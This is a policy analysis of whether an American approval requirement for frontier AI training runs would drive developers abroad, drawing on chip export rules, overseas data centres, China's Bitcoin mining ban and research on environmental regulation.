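A week before the rule took effect, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were also trying to rent more capacity because they feared tighter limits. They were reacting to a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Huang resigned days before officials issued the rule, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect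 access* (2026). An American approval law would probably cause a similar rush if companies knew its starting date well in advance, since they could begin large training runs before then.

This is strong evidence that training can move, but weaker evidence that American companies would move it. Alibaba and ByteDance got better chips by going abroad, whereas OpenAI would be leaving the country with by far the most chips. The Chinese government had no obvious reason to stop its companies from using foreign chips, but an American company would be trying to avoid its own government's rule, and that government could punish its managers and shut it out of its largest market.

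### American data centres abroad

American companies already own or are planning large sites abroad, so some could move a training run without waiting for a new site to be built. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) notes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta run data centres overseas and that Oracle has built some. In 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati company G42 announced a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, which would be enough for about three programmes the size of Grok 4's. War is a risk in the Gulf, and Epoch AI wrote in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt AI investment there.

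Companies build data centres abroad for many reasons, including cheap electricity, nearby customers and, increasingly, opposition at home. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, describe American communities turning against data centres and voters electing Democrats who promised to restrict them. If more sites went abroad after an approval law passed, it would therefore be hard to tell how many had moved because of the law.

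On 20 November, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres in other countries. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reported that Trump singled out a planned site in Finland and admitted that he had not yet told his officials about the idea. He named no rate, starting date or legal authority, so the tax may never be imposed. In the example above, a $1 billion tax on the foreign site would raise the cost of moving from $3.4 billion to $4.4 billion, and the break-even wait from five and a half months to about seven.

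The November chip rule is less strict for American companies. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI found trade records consistent with more than $3 billion of chips passing illegally through Malaysia to China. But the rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sale. An American developer could therefore equip a site in Malaysia with fewer formalities than a Malaysian company could.

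### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to decide in advance where anyone could train the largest models. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the work of the Commerce Department's export control office, required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. It then made exceptions according to the destination:

| Group | Examples | Treatment |
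|---|---|---|
| 18 partners | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea | Few limits for local companies that certified compliance |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, the United Arab Emirates | A national quota for 2025 to 2027, with more for approved data centres |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia | Existing strict controls |

Officials set the quotas so that countries in the middle group could develop models "short of the frontier". To get chips without a licence, a company in a partner country also had to promise not to rent customers from outside the partner countries enough computing power to train a controlled model. People everywhere could still use American models through apps and programming interfaces.

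According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, large American cloud providers also faced limits and had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. But the bureau wanted to allow some training abroad because it thought American developers might need large clusters there to stay ahead. It mainly wanted those clusters in places with a low risk of theft or diversion.

A rule like this would have made an approval regime much harder to escape, because few other countries would have had enough chips for a company refused permission in Texas. Most of those countries would have been American allies, which the US government could ask to adopt similar rules. But the quotas never came into use. In May 2025, after protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally cancelled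 most of the rule. So nobody can say whether the quotas would have kept training where officials wanted it, although the protests suggest that allies would resist a new attempt.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining is the best-measured case of computing moving after a ban. Miners run specialised computers that make enormous numbers of guesses, and a correct guess earns new bitcoins. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimate each country's share of the worldwide guessing speed, or hashrate, from data that groups of miners provide.

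China banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021, and the industry appeared at first to have left the country within months. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, the world's hashrate fell 38 percent that month, and China's declared share, which had been 75.5 percent in September 2019, dropped to zero. By January 2022 the worldwide total was recovering, and its figures showed the United States with the largest share, at 37.8 percent.

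But much of China's Bitcoin mining had left before the ban or never left. Rauchs (2021), who led the Cambridge research, found that China's share was already falling sharply before the crackdown. By January 2022, China was back in second place with 21.1 percent, which Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) attributes to covert mining. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reported that the data suggest some miners had hidden behind foreign internet addresses until they felt safe. If so, some of the mining that seemed to have left when China's recorded share hit zero in July 2021 never did. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025), using data from another provider, put China's share at 14 percent four years after the ban.

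Bitcoin mining is much easier to move or hide than a frontier run. Each machine works on its own, so a miner can sell some, ship the rest in containers or scatter them among warehouses. A training cluster needs tens of thousands of closely connected chips at one site or a few linked sites, and a 0.3 GW site would be hard to conceal. Miners also don't need customers, because a bitcoin is worth the same wherever it is mined, while an AI developer has to sell its model under its own name.

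Chinese companies made most of the world's Bitcoin mining machines, but Beijing did not stop them from selling to miners abroad. The United States could refuse to supply the chips for a relocated training run. China also imposed a complete ban, and the miners who stayed were willing to break the law, whereas an approval rule would leave companies a legal way to continue at home. The Bitcoin case is therefore a better guide to what might follow an outright American halt than to the effects of a licence that most applicants receive.

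### Do environmental rules push factories abroad?

Economists have studied for decades whether strict pollution rules drive factories to countries with looser ones. In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), Rema Hanna followed American multinational companies from 1966 to 1999. American air pollution rules were stricter in some places and industries than in others, so Hanna could compare companies that faced tougher rules with those that did not. The tougher rules led affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 percent and their foreign output by 9 percent. These companies did not favour developing countries, which they might have done if they had been seeking the weakest rules.

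Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed many such studies in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017). They found losses of trade, jobs and factories in the short run, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These losses were small compared with other changes in where companies produce. For most manufacturers, controlling pollution costs little compared with wages, materials and transport.

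These findings support Alexander's view that a 1 to 2 percent cost would not make an industry relocate. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of delays and refusals, because pollution rules usually add to a factory's costs without stopping it from operating. Relocation is also more tempting for an AI developer than for a cement company, because a developer can send a finished model across a border in minutes at almost no cost, while steel and cement are expensive to ship.

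American clean air rules apply where a factory operates, so a company can make steel abroad and sell it to Americans without meeting them. But an approval law could also apply to any model sold in the United States, wherever the developer trained it. The EU's AI Act already works this way in its own market, though it doesn't require approval. Under such a law, a developer would gain little by moving abroad unless it was willing to give up the American market.

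### How American rules can reach abroad

The United States could extend an approval rule abroad through chip sales, cloud providers and company ownership, of which chip sales are the most powerful. Under the "foreign direct product rule", American export law covers many chips made abroad with American technology, even if they never enter the United States. The Diffusion Rule extended this to advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, and the Trump administration kept that extension when it cancelled most of the rest. Officials could therefore license chip sales on the condition that the buyer does not train above a threshold without approval.

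Such conditions work best for new chips, but the November rule is also meant to cover those already installed. It applies if the chips' use later changes, for example when a data centre begins serving a large Chinese customer, even if the chips have changed hands. Data centres that were already providing such services have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's claims about earlier arrangements contestable. Even so, a data centre that hopes to buy Nvidia's next chips has good reason to comply. Private suppliers can add their own conditions. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that Nvidia had told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China.

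The government's authority over cloud services is weaker. For almost 20 years, it did not treat the supply of computing power over the internet as an export, according to Mondaq. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to change this. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would give the Commerce Department power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The Senate must approve it before this Congress ends in January 2027. The November rule avoids part of this problem by regulating the chips in the data centre instead of the customer's connection to it. American cloud providers are easy to regulate at home, and a law requiring them to ask large customers for proof of approval would cover much of the world's computing power.

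Rules based on ownership apply wherever a company operates. The November rule covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the subsidiary is in Singapore. Congress could similarly require approval for any training run by a company with an American parent. A developer could not avoid that requirement by opening a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi; it would have to stop being an American company. Such rules can be difficult to enforce, partly because they affect relations between governments. A separate rule that would extend American restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies has been on hold since November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) postponed it again, to January 2027.

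### The push towards independent supply

Every new condition on American chips gives foreign buyers another reason to want chips from elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November rule, said the United States wanted the whole world to adopt its technology. Adding conditions is in tension with that goal. A Gulf government might accept controls against smuggling to China, but it would be less willing to let officials in Washington veto its own national model.

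Rhodium Group described the Diffusion Rule as an attempt to make other countries dependent on American AI before China had enough chips to offer an alternative. It also called the October 2023 controls a bet that partners would eventually go along and that time favored the United States, even as China and others looked for substitutes.

US allies have not always followed US policy on export controls. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict spare parts and upgrades for chip-making machines in China, but as of early 2025 they had refused to stop their companies from servicing machines already there. The companies argued that Chinese engineers trained on the equipment would quickly take over the work, which would make China independent sooner and leave foreign suppliers unable to see what its factories were doing. An approval rule that relied on allies would give them a similar choice between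 following US policy and protecting their own companies.

For the next few years, most buyers will have no alternative to chips that come with American conditions. Huawei cannot make enough chips even for its customers in China. American pressure would therefore work best at first and weaken as other suppliers grew. A temporary approval rule might end before the alternatives were ready, but a permanent one would need allies to apply similar rules. A Korean or French developer would then have less reason to look for chips free of American conditions, because its own government would require approval anyway.
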